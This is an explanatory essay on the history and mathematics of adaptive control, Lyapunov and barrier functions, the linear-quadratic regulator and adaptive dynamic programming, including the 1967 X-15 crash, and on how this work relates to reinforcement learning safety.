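# Why control theory's provably safe learning and deep reinforcement learning safety developed apart

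## Control theory, reinforcement learning and what they share

Control theory is the branch of engineering that makes machines and processes behave as intended by measuring what they do and correcting them. Thermostats, autopilots and chemical plants depend on it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choice of actions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) treats both as the same problem of designing a rule that drives a changing system towards a goal.

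Since the 1960s, control engineers have built controllers that learn while the machine is running, with mathematical proofs that the learning will not make the machine unstable. After 2015, machine-learning researchers began working on the safety of deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, but they borrowed little from the engineers. Both groups still start from the same few ideas.

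### A broom on an open hand

A person who balances a broom upright on an open palm is operating a control system. The broom is the *plant*, the thing being controlled. Its *state* is the set of numbers that, together with the hand's movement, determines how it will move next. Here those numbers are how far the broom leans and how fast it is tipping. The *controller* is the rule that turns the state into an *action*, here a movement of the hand. Machine-learning researchers call this rule a *policy*. *Feedback* means that the person keeps observing the state and chooses each action based on it. Someone who performed a memorised sequence of hand movements with closed eyes would drop the broom because they could not correct for disturbances such as a draught.

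An *equilibrium* is a state that persists if nothing disturbs it. A perfectly upright broom on a still hand is in equilibrium, but the equilibrium is unstable because the slightest lean grows. A broom hanging straight down from a hook is in a *stable* equilibrium because a small push produces only a small swing. If the swing also dies away, as it does with friction, the equilibrium is *asymptotically stable*. The upright broom lacks this stability, so the hand has to supply it through feedback.

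### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

Engineers can prove that a system is stable without solving its equations of motion, which nobody can do for most systems. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), the notes for a course at MIT, shows how with a hanging pendulum. Friction can only remove energy. If the damping coefficient is b and the angular speed is ω, the total mechanical energy changes at the rate −bω², which is never positive. At the end of each swing ω is zero for an instant and the energy stops falling, so the proof also has to note that the pendulum cannot stay there. The pendulum must therefore settle, whatever path it takes.

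A *Lyapunov function*, which owes its name to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, generalises energy to systems that have no useful mechanical energy. Write f(x, u) for the state that follows state x under action u, and π(x) for the action that the controller chooses. A function V is a Lyapunov function for the target state x* if

- V(x*) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state;
- V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ V(x), so that V never rises from one step to the next.

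V is like a bowl with the target at the bottom. A state that starts below a given height can never climb above it, so a state that starts close to the target stays close, which is called stability. If V strictly decreases over time everywhere except at the target, the state also converges to the target.

Often the third condition holds only near the target. The function can then be used to show that certain states belong to the *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the system returns to the target. In Tedrake's example, a single state variable x changes at the rate −x + x³. With V = x²/2, the rate of change of V is −x² + x⁴, which is negative for every nonzero x between −1 and 1. The system therefore returns to zero from any start in that interval, but x diverges if it starts below −1 or above 1.

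Someone has to find V, because the theory does not supply it. Vernade and colleagues describe this as hard work that demands skill and experience. They say that much of the adaptive control literature of the past three decades, thousands of papers, is devoted to constructing such functions.

Stability leaves something out. A person can balance the broom faultlessly and walk into a wall. Control engineers use *safety* for the requirement that the state never leave a permitted set, and they prove it with a *barrier function*. In the convention of Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, this is a function h that is positive inside the permitted set, zero on its edge and negative outside. (Some texts, Tedrake's among them, reverse the sign.) In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved, for smooth enough h, that the state stays inside if and only if h is not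 decreasing at the edge. Others rediscovered the result around 1970 and again in the 2000s. The modern condition covers the interior of the set as well:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

Let h be the distance to the wall in metres, let α(h) = 0.5h, and suppose the person can change walking speed at will. The condition allows the person to approach at up to two metres per second when four metres from the wall, half a metre per second when one metre away, and not at all when at the wall. Some earlier definitions required that h never decrease, which would have forbidden any step towards the wall, even from the far side of the room. A Lyapunov function can also prove safety, because the state cannot move outwards across its contours, but it imposes this restriction at every smaller contour too, which safety does not require.

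Proving that a system is safe doesn't prove that it is stable, or vice versa. For example, someone balancing a broom who drops it and stands still will never hit a wall, but they have failed to keep the broom upright. Ames and colleagues relate this difference to an older distinction in computer science between proving that bad things never happen and proving that good things eventually do. They judge that control theory had given safety much less attention than stability.

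### Cost-to-go and the Bellman equation

Many controllers will keep a broom upright, some with wild lunges and some with small corrections. To choose among them, optimal control assigns a cost c(x, u) to each step, such as a penalty for leaning plus a penalty for effort. The *cost-to-go* of a state is the total cost from that state onwards under a given controller. Reinforcement learning usually uses reward, which is cost with its sign reversed, and the corresponding total is the *value function*.

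Minimising a sum over an endless sequence of actions looks hopeless. Dynamic programming, which the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, reduces the task to one step at a time. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, explain the principle with a drive down the American west coast: if the best route from Seattle to Los Angeles passes through San Francisco, then its last part is the best route from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The optimal cost-to-go J must therefore satisfy

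J(x) = minimum over u of [ c(x, u) + J(f(x, u)) ].

This is the *Bellman equation*. If J is known, looking one step ahead is enough to act optimally. If the next state is partly random, its expected cost-to-go replaces J(f(x, u)). Reinforcement learning usually multiplies that term by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that later costs count less and the infinite sum stays finite.

But J has to be right at every state, and a table of its values grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which is Bellman's "curse of dimensionality". Hardt and Recht point to two important cases that dynamic programming can solve efficiently. One is a problem with few states and few actions. The other is the linear-quadratic regulator, where control theory and reinforcement learning overlap most exactly.

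### The linear-quadratic regulator

In a *linear-quadratic regulator* the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. A crude version of the broom has a single state variable x, the lean, which grows by a fifth at each step unless the hand acts:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), with cost x² + u² at each step.

Suppose that the optimal cost-to-go has the form J(x) = px² for some number p. The Bellman equation becomes

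px² = minimum over u of [ x² + u² + p(1.2x + u)² ].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −1.2px/(1 + p). Substituting this back gives p = 1 + 1.44p/(1 + p), or p² − 1.44p − 1 = 0. The roots are 1.952 and −0.512, and p must be 1.952 because a sum of squares cannot be negative. The optimal controller is therefore u = −0.794x, which makes the next state 1.2x − 0.794x = 0.406x. The lean would grow by 20 per cent a step without control, but the controller shrinks it by about 60 per cent a step. With several state variables, the numbers become matrices and the quadratic equation for p becomes the *Riccati equation*, but the derivation is the same.

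From a lean of 10 the run goes as follows.

| Step | State x | Action u | Cost paid | Cost-to-go before the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | −7.94 | 162.97 | 195.22 |
| 1 | 4.06 | −3.23 | 26.93 | 32.25 |
| 2 | 1.65 | −1.31 | 4.45 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −0.53 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

At each step in the table, the cost-to-go falls by exactly the cost of that step. For example, a cost-to-go of 195.22 minus a step cost of 162.97 leaves 32.25. The Bellman equation guarantees this, because under the optimal action J(x) equals the cost of the current step plus the cost-to-go of the next state. In the formulas, the fall is 1.952(1 − 0.406²)x² and the step cost is (1 + 0.794²)x², and both equal 1.630x².

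So J is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and strictly decreasing along the system's path to the target, which makes it a Lyapunov function. The calculation that found the optimal controller also produced the proof of stability, so no separate search for a Lyapunov function was needed. The same holds for route-finding on a graph. *Lyapunov functions in planning* describes the optimal cost-to-go as a discrete Lyapunov function, which decreases with every optimal move until it reaches zero at the goal.

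### Where the coincidence ends

An optimal cost-to-go must decrease at the exact rate the Bellman equation sets at each state, while a Lyapunov function only has to decrease. As Tedrake points out, this makes Lyapunov functions much easier to find for complicated systems, so an engineer who wants stability and doesn't need optimality has good reason not to solve the Bellman equation.

With discounting, the optimal controller can fail to stabilise the system. In the broom example, this happens once γ falls below about 0.16. At γ = 0.1 the optimal action is only −0.124x, and the lean grows by almost 8 per cent at each step. This growth is optimal because each step's cost counts for a tenth of the one before. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two state variables in which the optimal controller is unstable for γ between 0.02 and 0.12 and stable on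 either side. An existing condition, which uses the discounted cost-to-go as the Lyapunov function, certifies stability in that example only for γ of 0.97 or above, while the paper's new condition does so down to 0.30. One remedy is to add a suitable quadratic term to the cost-to-go. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) starts from a theorem that, for linear systems, the corrected function is a valid certificate if γ is large enough.

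A controller that is optimal for its model can be unstable on the real system. The worked example assumes that the hand has exactly the stated effect on the broom. If the true effect is b times as strong, the next state is (1.2 − 0.794b)x, and the broom stays up for any b between about 0.25 and 2.77. Optimality does not guarantee such a wide margin. Hardt and Recht construct a harmless-looking regulator with no margin at all. Its state holds two numbers. Each action becomes the second number and moves into the first place one step later, and the regulator minimizes only the squared difference between the two. The optimal action is to repeat the second number. If the real actuator is even slightly stronger than the model assumes, the state grows without limit.

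### Common ancestry

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts that in 1959 Bellman and his colleague Robert Kalaba divided control problems into deterministic, stochastic and adaptive ones. They used "adaptive" for problems in which the designer knows very little about the system's dynamics, or even about the statistics of the noise, which is close to a definition of reinforcement learning.

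A year later the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum identified the central difficulty of such problems. In his theory of *dual control*, every action both steers the plant and probes it for information. A person balancing a broom of unknown weight can learn something about it by jiggling it slightly, but the jiggle also disturbs the balance. Probing too much worsens control, but being too cautious slows learning. Machine-learning researchers call this the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation.

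The two fields also began with the same learning rule. At MIT in 1958, Whitaker's group tuned an aircraft's controller in flight by gradient descent, adjusting its parameters in the direction that reduced the error (the "MIT rule"). About a year later, Widrow and Hoff trained a pattern classifier in the same way. Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, credit these two publications with starting both machine learning and model reference adaptive control, in which the controlled system learns to imitate a reference system. The settings differed in a way that mattered later, because an aircraft's next state depends on the current parameters and a classifier's next input does not. A bad adjustment in flight can therefore lead to further bad adjustments.

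By the early 1990s some researchers were arguing that the two fields belonged together. Sutton, Barto and Williams made the case to control engineers in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (1992), published in a control engineering magazine after a talk at the American Control Conference the year before. They divided control problems into tracking, where the plant must follow a given path, and optimisation, where it must do as well as possible by some measure. Almost all adaptive methods dealt with tracking. But the designer of a walking robot may be unable to specify the right path for each limb, and can still require the robot to move forward, keep its balance and avoid damage. The few existing adaptive methods for optimisation were mostly *indirect*, meaning that they estimated a model of the plant and recomputed the controller from it at every step, which took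 a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning offered a *direct* method that did not need a model.

Their example was Q-learning, which the British computer scientist Christopher Watkins had introduced in 1989. Q(x, u) is the cost of taking action u now and acting optimally afterwards, in other words the bracket in the Bellman equation. After each observed step from x to x′ at cost c, the algorithm moves its estimate a fraction β of the way towards what it has just seen:

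Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + β[ c + γ · (minimum over v of Q(x′, v)) − Q(x, u) ].

Watkins had proved that for finite problems the estimates converge to the true values with probability one, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Sutton and colleagues call this a weak condition, because any algorithm that solves the problem would have to meet it. It is severe for a physical plant, because the learner must keep trying even the actions that drop the broom, and the theorem does not protect the plant while the estimates are converging. Sutton and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knew how far the guarantee extended when a neural network or another approximation replaced the table of values.

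In 1992, Bradtke's *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation* presented what he believed to be the first proof that this kind of reinforcement learning converges with continuous states and actions. His algorithm for the linear-quadratic regulator learns the Q-function of the current controller from data, improves the controller, and repeats, without a model of the plant. On a simulated flexible beam with 20 state variables, it came within machine precision of the optimal controller after eight improvements, each made after 500 time steps. The proof relies on conditions familiar to control engineers. The starting controller must already stabilise the plant, and the data must satisfy *persistent excitation*, meaning that they vary enough in every direction to identify the unknown parameters.

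Bradtke also showed that, on such problems with one state variable, Watkins's original rule can settle on either of two solutions, and the wrong one yields a controller that destabilises the plant. The discarded root in the broom calculation, −0.512, is a solution of the same type, and the controller built from it would multiply the lean by 2.46 at every step. One can discard that root when working on paper, but Bradtke's learning algorithm settled on the bad solution whenever it started close enough to it.

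### Three research communities

Three communities have developed these ideas. *Adaptive control*, which grew out of the aircraft autopilots of the 1950s, adjusts a controller's parameters while the plant is running, using a rule that comes with a proof of stability. *Adaptive dynamic programming* is control engineers' version of reinforcement learning. Its researchers approximate the optimal cost-to-go from data and try to prove that the approximation converges and the plant stays stable. *Deep RL safety*, the youngest of the three, is part of machine learning. Its researchers try to keep agents trained by deep reinforcement learning from causing harm, often by limiting expected harm while the agent maximises its reward.

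## Adaptive control: stay stable while learning

Adaptive control starts from the fact that an aircraft in flight, a ship or a chemical reactor can't be restarted after a bad trial. The plant keeps moving while the controller learns, so every wrong setting acts on a real machine. Eventual convergence, which Watkins's theorem guarantees for Q-learning, is therefore not enough. The engineer wants a limit on how far the state can stray that holds from the first second, however wrong the initial guess at the unknown parameters.

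A controller trained beforehand may still have to learn again in service, because the plant's behaviour changes. Fuel burns off, parts wear, actuators fail, and an aircraft re-entering the atmosphere responds to its rudder quite differently from one at its peak altitude. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the order of work the field settled on. Designers first look for a controller that keeps the plant stable although its parameters are unknown, then try to estimate those parameters accurately, and optimise last. Such controllers need no training phase, exploration or simulation, and in most cases the stability guarantee holds from any starting point.

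Engineers arrived at this order after trying something bolder.

### The MIT rule

The MIT rule of 1958 adjusts a controller parameter θ to shrink the error e between the aircraft's response and that of a reference model:

dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ,

where γ sets the speed of learning. This is gradient descent on e²/2, and it has two weak points. Computing ∂e/∂θ exactly requires plant parameters that nobody knows, so designers substituted those of the reference model, as Åström (2020), in *Adaptive Control*, shows for a simple plant. The derivative also describes the effect of a fixed θ, whereas the rule keeps changing θ while the plant is still responding to earlier values.

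Suppose that a plant obeys y″ + y′ + y = θr, where r is a constant command, and that the reference model is the same equation with θ = 1. For a fixed θ the plant's response is θ times the model's. Once the model has settled at r, the derivative ∂e/∂θ therefore equals r and the rule becomes dθ/dt = −γre. Combining the equations gives

e‴ + e″ + e′ + γr²e = 0,

whose solutions die away only if γr² is below 1. With γ = 0.1 the error vanishes under a command of 3 and grows without limit under a command of 4. The plant responds late, so the rule goes on pushing θ in one direction after it has already gone far enough. Annaswamy and Fradkov likewise associate the instability with a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter.

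Engineers flew adaptive controllers before they could analyse them. Åström calls the 1950s and 1960s "the brave era" of adaptive flight control and describes its method as "Develop an idea, hack a system, simulate and fly!" MIT's system went into an F-101A fighter, and a rival system from Honeywell went into the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space.

### The X-15 crash of November 1967

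Honeywell's MH-96 controller did not use the MIT rule. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that it multiplied the difference between the desired and measured turning rates by a gain. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the pilot's commands more closely, but too high a gain makes any such loop oscillate. The MH-96 therefore measured its own output at the frequencies where oscillation would first appear, lowered the gain when it detected oscillation, and raised it otherwise. It was designed to work near the edge of instability and had no stability proof. Pilots generally rated the one X-15 that carried it as good as or better than the two with fixed gains, especially during re-entry.

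On 15 November 1967 that aircraft made its 65th flight, with Major Michael Adams at the controls. Barshi, Statler and Orr give the sequence to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and the aircraft slowly yawed off its heading while ground control told Adams he was "looking real good". Near the top of the climb he switched to direct control of the small steering rockets and did not correct the yaw, probably because he was reading a dual-purpose display in the wrong mode. The aircraft spun three turns and came out in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation, which drove the control surfaces back and forth to their stops.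 Seventeen seconds after that the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

The joint Air Force and NASA board reported in January 1968. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the investigation found that technical and aerodynamic problems had added to the pilot's workload and that vertigo had contributed. The board recommended adding a heading indicator to the control room and screening pilots for vertigo. The adaptive controller also drew attention, and Aviation Week published part of the findings in *X-15 Crash Spurs Adaptive Control Study* (1968).

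NASA reopened the case decades later. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Barshi and colleagues conclude that it began with the electrical disturbance and that the underlying cause was management's failure to require environmental testing of the experimental equipment. They also fault the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams. They find no evidence that disorientation impaired him during the boost phase or the experimental manoeuvres.

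They fault the adaptive controller for its known tendency to oscillate at or near maximum gain, and for a design that allowed a failure inside it to interfere with the pilot's control. They attribute the aircraft's destruction to loads from the oscillation, which Adams would probably have prevented if he had disengaged the MH-96, as he was supposed to, when he took manual control. So other failures had already put the aircraft into a dive when the adaptive controller broke it up. In his notes, Åström blames logic that raised the gain too slowly, which is hard to reconcile with an oscillation typical of gains that are too high.

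In 2008, Dydek and colleagues asked what a modern controller would have done. They modelled the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and their simulation reproduced the drift in heading, the spin and the limit cycle. A modern adaptive controller with a stability proof recovered from the same fault. They concluded that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. The simulation does not support so broad a claim, because they assumed the 80 per cent loss and had designed the new controller to handle that kind of fault. They also replaced the pilot with an automatic loop, which left out the misread display and the false reassurance from the ground.

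The search for proofs began before the crash. Shackcloth and Butchart proposed Lyapunov's method for adaptive systems in 1965, and Parks did so in 1966, in response to the instability of the MIT rule.

### Choosing the Lyapunov function first

Their redesign reversed the order of work. The designer first writes down a Lyapunov function that includes the parameter error, then chooses a learning rule that makes the function decrease.

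The simplest case has one state variable and one unknown. The plant is

dx/dt = ax + u,

where a may be positive, in which case x runs away unless the controller acts. If a were known, u = −kx with any fixed k above a would bring x to zero. As a is unknown, let k grow for as long as x differs from zero:

u = −kx, dk/dt = gx²,

where g > 0 sets the speed of learning. To prove that this works, pick any m > 0, call k* = a + m a good enough gain, and define

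V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g).

V is positive except where x = 0 and k = k*. Its rate of change has two parts. The first is x · dx/dt = (a − k)x². The second is (k − k*)/g · dk/dt = (k − k*)x². The unknown a and the changing k cancel in the sum:

dV/dt = (a − k + k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −mx².

V never increases, so x and k stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the integral of mx² over all time is finite. Because x changes at a limited rate, it must then go to zero (Barbalat's lemma). The controller never uses a, m or k*, which appear only in the proof.

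This example is simple enough to solve further. While the system runs, x² + (k − a)²/g stays constant, which gives the largest x and the final k exactly. For a = 1 and an initial k of 0:

| Learning speed g | Initial x | Largest x | Final k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 11.05 |

Every row is stable, but in the third the state grows tenfold before the gain is large enough to stop it. The proof guarantees that the state stays bounded, but not that the bound is small, so a plant with a wall at x = 5 would hit it. Fast learning avoids the excursion but leaves a high final gain, which causes trouble when the plant has delays.

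Some later designs build the limit on x into the proof. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe *barrier Lyapunov functions*, which replace the x² term in V with one such as log(L²/(L² − x²)). This term grows without bound as x approaches the permitted limit L, so proving that V stays finite also proves that x never reaches L.

### Following a reference model

Most machines have to do more than return to zero. In model-reference adaptive control, the designer expresses the desired response to commands as a reference model for the plant to imitate. Åström's example is the plant dy/dt = −ay + bu with a and b both unknown. The reference model is dyₘ/dt = −aₘyₘ + bₘr, where r is the command, and the controller is u = θ₁r − θ₂y. If θ₁ = bₘ/b and θ₂ = (aₘ − a)/b, the plant reproduces the model exactly. With e = y − yₘ, the same kind of Lyapunov argument yields the learning rule

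dθ₁/dt = −γre, dθ₂/dt = γye,

under which V falls at the rate aₘe². The MIT rule for this plant differs only in passing r and y through a filter first. Leaving out the filter gives a rule with a proof.

The proof assumes that ideal values of θ₁ and θ₂ exist, meaning that some setting of the controller's parameters reproduces the desired behaviour exactly. This *matching assumption* becomes restrictive when there are several state variables. If the plant is dx/dt = Ax + bu, with a matrix A and a single action u, there must be a row of gains θ* for which A + bθ* equals the matrix of the reference model. The action can alter A only in the direction of b, so it cannot correct errors in any other direction.

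Tracking can succeed even if θ₁ and θ₂ never approach their ideal values. Take a = 1, b = 0.5 and aₘ = bₘ = 2, so the ideal values are 4 and 2. Under a constant command, the plant settles at the right output whenever θ₁ = θ₂ + 2, so 3 and 1 work as well as 4 and 2. Once the error is zero, the learning rule stops changing the parameters. A constant command doesn't contain enough information to distinguish such pairs. That requires persistent excitation, which formally means that the signals multiplying the unknown parameters vary by at least a minimum amount in every direction over every time window of some fixed length. In Åström's examples, a constant signal can identify one parameter and a single sine wave can identify two.

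Feedback can also make the parameters impossible to identify. Suppose a plant multiplies its output by 0.9 at each step and adds half the action, and the controller always applies −0.2 times the output. The output then shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at each step. A plant that multiplies its output by 0.7 and subtracts half the action would produce the same data with the same controller. An observer cannot even tell whether the action raises or lowers the output, however long the loop runs, unless some other signal disturbs the pattern.

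Engineers could guarantee persistent excitation by deliberately disturbing the plant, but that would be unwelcome in an airliner or a refinery. Annaswamy and Fradkov consider it central that tracking doesn't need persistent excitation, because the guarantee holds even if the parameter estimates never become correct.

### Rohrs's objection

In 1979 and 1980, several groups finally extended these proofs to plants whose state the controller cannot fully measure. But every real plant has bounded disturbances and *unmodelled dynamics*, meaning fast behaviour that the model leaves out, and in 1982 Rohrs and colleagues objected that either could still make designs with proofs go unstable.

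The one-variable example shows how this happens. Add a constant disturbance d, such as a steady wind:

dx/dt = ax − kx + d, dk/dt = gx².

The gain k can never fall, since gx² is never negative. Nor can it level off. If it did, x would have to go to zero, but at x = 0 the disturbance pushes x away again. So k rises without limit. Once it is large, x stays close to d/(k − a), and substituting this into the learning rule gives

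k ≈ a + (3gd²t)^(1/3).

The drift is slow, and the plant's output shows no sign of trouble because x keeps shrinking as k grows. But suppose each action takes a tenth of a second to reach the plant, a delay the model leaves out. With a = 1, the loop is then unstable for any k above about 15. With g = d = 1, k reaches that value after about a quarter of an hour, when x has fallen to 0.07. Then x begins to oscillate. The oscillation raises k faster, the higher k makes the oscillation worse, and the learning rule has no way to lower k.

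Annaswamy and Fradkov compare the drift to *windup* in ordinary controllers, where a term that accumulates error keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove. Engineers responded by changing the learning rule, as shown below for the example with a = d = g = 1.

| Modification | Rule for dk/dt | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | gx² − σk | k settles where growth and leak balance |
| Dead zone | gx² if the size of x exceeds δ, otherwise 0 | With δ = 0.25, k stops near 5 |
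| Projection | gx², but k may not pass a preset ceiling | With a ceiling of 10, k stops there |
| Normalisation | gx²/(1 + x²) | Limits the speed of learning; the drift continues |

Leakage has the neatest proof. With the same V as before, the new rate of change satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −mx²/2 − σ(k − k*)²/(2g) + d²/(2m) + σk*²/(2g).

The last two terms are constants, and the first two grow with x² and (k − k*)². V therefore falls whenever x or k is far enough from its target, so both stay bounded. With σ = 0.01, x settles at 0.23 and k at about 5.3, well below the limit that the delay imposes. Machine-learning researchers use the same technique, a penalty on large parameters, and call it regularisation.

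Leakage makes performance worse when there is no disturbance. With d = 0 and an initial x of 1, the plain rule brings x to zero and keeps it there. With leakage, k decays once x is small and eventually falls below a, where it is too low to control the plant. After about 200 seconds of calm, x jumps to about 0.7 before k recovers. Progressively smaller jumps follow until x settles at 0.1 instead of zero. The other repairs also require knowledge that the original rule did not need. For instance, a projection ceiling must lie above a and below the limit set by the delay, both of which are unknown.

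Sudden episodes of this kind also occur without leakage, and engineers call them *bursting*. When the signals vary too little to determine the parameters, small disturbances can slowly push the estimates towards values that destabilise the loop. The error then surges, which provides enough excitation for the estimates to recover, and the drift begins again. Persistent excitation prevents this. Narendra and Annaswamy proved in 1986 that one class of adaptive systems stays bounded if the excitation is large enough relative to the disturbance, and that with too little excitation some disturbances make the parameters diverge. Safe operation therefore doesn't require accurate learning when the model is correct and there are no disturbances, but when there are disturbances the designer needs either excitation or a modified rule.

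### Backstepping

The matching assumption fails when an unknown effect enters where the action can't reach directly. Suppose x₁ changes at the rate x₂ + θx₁², with θ unknown, and the action u sets only the rate of change of x₂. Then no choice of u can cancel θx₁² immediately.

*Backstepping*, which several groups developed from the end of the 1980s, treats x₂ as if it were the action for the first equation. The designer works out the value that x₂ ought to have, here −c₁x₁ − qx₁², where q is the current estimate of θ and c₁ is a positive constant. The real action then drives x₂ towards that moving value. If z is the remaining gap between the two, the Lyapunov function is

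V = x₁²/2 + z²/2 + (q − θ)²/(2g).

A single learning rule for q cancels the unknown terms in both equations, and V falls at the rate c₁x₁² + c₂z², where c₂ is a second positive constant. If more variables lie between the action and the unknown effect, the designer repeats the step and adds a term to V for each one.

Vernade and colleagues stress that the method tolerates parameter errors of any size. It also gave other engineers a procedure for finding a Lyapunov function for plants of this chain-like form. Annaswamy and Fradkov count more than a thousand papers applying it to adaptive control between 2011 and 2020.

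### What the proofs assume

Annaswamy and Fradkov are candid that the guarantees depend on prior knowledge of the plant. The main requirements are these.

- The designer knows the structure of the equations and lacks only the values of some constants. In most proofs these constants must also enter linearly. A neural network meets this condition if only its last layer learns while the others stay fixed. Proofs for networks that adjust their hidden layers as well are rare.
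- The matching assumption holds, or the plant has a form that backstepping can handle.
- The designer knows the direction in which the action pushes. If the sign of u in the one-variable example is wrong, then with a = g = 1 and an initial x of 1 the state becomes infinite after exactly one second. In 1983 Nussbaum found a way to do without this knowledge, but relaxations of this sort can bring very high gains and poor robustness.
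- The controller can measure the full state. If it sees only an output, the plant must have what engineers call stable zeros, which excludes, for example, an aircraft whose height dips before it climbs.

Physical limits on the action, such as a rudder's maximum angle or a motor's maximum torque, weaken the result further. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that with such limits the guarantee remains global only for plants that are stable without control. For other plants, it holds within a region of attraction. A talk abstract on the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Practical Adaptive Control* page describes "glaring gaps" in areas including bounds on behaviour during learning and rules for choosing the free parameters.

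### In flight and in industry

Adaptive controllers have nevertheless been used outside the laboratory. The US Air Force, the Navy and NASA have worked with industry on adaptive flight control since the early 1990s. Annaswamy and Fradkov list the X-36, an experimental tailless aircraft, and the JDAM guided bomb among the platforms that have used it, and Åström adds NASA's AirSTAR test aircraft. The adaptive controller that NASA selected for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

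Industry mostly chose an indirect method, the *self-tuning regulator*, which keeps re-estimating its model of the plant from recent data. In 1973 Swedish engineers used a home-made modem to connect an ore crusher in Kiruna to a computer in Lund, 1,400 kilometres away, and raised production by 15 per cent. Adaptive autopilots for ships cut fuel use by 3 per cent. ASEA, later part of ABB, launched a commercial product in the early 1980s. Other applications include paper machines, cement mills and diesel engines.

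These successes are weaker evidence for the practical value of the stability proofs than they might seem. The ore crusher was running seven years before Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines published their stability proof for such regulators. The proofs also did not bring wide adoption. Åström asks why self-tuning regulators are not more common and recalls that ASEA found the technology hard to hand over to its ordinary sales and commissioning staff. Annaswamy and Fradkov suggest that many applications do not need tuning in real time, or cannot justify the added complexity.

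### A checklist for learning controllers

Miroslav Krstic, who helped develop adaptive backstepping, argued in the seminar talk *Control has met learning* (Krstic, 2021) that six decades of adaptive control had either overcome many of the difficulties of combining feedback with online learning or shown them to be insurmountable. The field's results are therefore a "checklist" for newer methods, including reinforcement learning. The checklist includes properties that a learning controller should guarantee and a record of which properties researchers have already demonstrated or given up as hopeless.

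The results above suggest checking whether the state stays bounded during learning as well as after it, whether the guarantee survives a steady disturbance and a small delay, and whether the parameters can drift while performance looks good. They also suggest not expecting a controller to identify its plant from quiet data. The three checks apply however the controller represents what it has learned. Annaswamy and Fradkov give the example of a neural network trained extensively on one plant. If the plant then changes unexpectedly, the loop is highly prone to bursting, and they call the analysis of that case an open problem.

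The argument is weaker as a guide to what researchers should do next. Adaptive control developed its answers for plants with known equations and a reference to follow, and a robot that learns to run from camera images has neither. For such a robot, the checklist identifies the missing guarantees but gives no way to obtain them. It also gives low priority to optimising performance. Annaswamy and Fradkov acknowledge that their field has limited its goals to the plant's present behaviour, because optimising over all future time while still estimating the plant is "difficult if not impossible".

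## Adaptive dynamic programming: learn the optimal controller with a proof

Adaptive dynamic programming (ADP) aims to minimise cost over all future time on a plant whose equations are partly unknown, a task that adaptive control had set aside. ADP researchers took their proof technique from adaptive control. They treat the weights of a neural network as the unknown parameters in a Lyapunov proof, as Wallace and Si explain in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control* (2023).

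### Critics, and several names for one idea

Paul Werbos, an early advocate of neural networks in control, dates his first design to his 1971 PhD proposal. In that design, a *critic* estimates the cost-to-go, and an *actor*, the controller, learns to choose actions that lower the critic's estimate. In his simplest version, heuristic dynamic programming, the critic's estimate for each state moves towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, which is the cost of the step just taken plus the critic's estimate for the next state. In dual heuristic programming, the critic estimates the slope of the cost-to-go in each state variable, because the direction in which the actor should change its action depends on that slope. A third version trains the critic on both the cost-to-go and its slope.

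In Werbos's *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs* (1998), the simplest version is very close to adaptive control when the plant is linear. An adaptive controller typically minimises the sum of squared tracking errors at the next step. Werbos's controller minimises a weighted sum, with weights learned by the critic, so that an error counts for more if it will have worse consequences later. If the critic converges to the right weights, its estimate is a Lyapunov function for the whole system. But Werbos concluded that none of the established training methods was unconditionally stable during training, even for a linear plant without noise. The variants that were stable in that case almost always settled on wrong weights once the plant was noisy.

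Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis of MIT came to similar methods from optimisation and stochastic control, and called them *neuro-dynamic programming*, the title of their 1996 book. They worked mainly on Markov decision processes, in which time moves in steps and the next state is partly random. They asked when an approximate cost-to-go converges and how far from the optimum the resulting decisions can be. They paid less attention to whether a physical plant stays stable while the approximation is converging.

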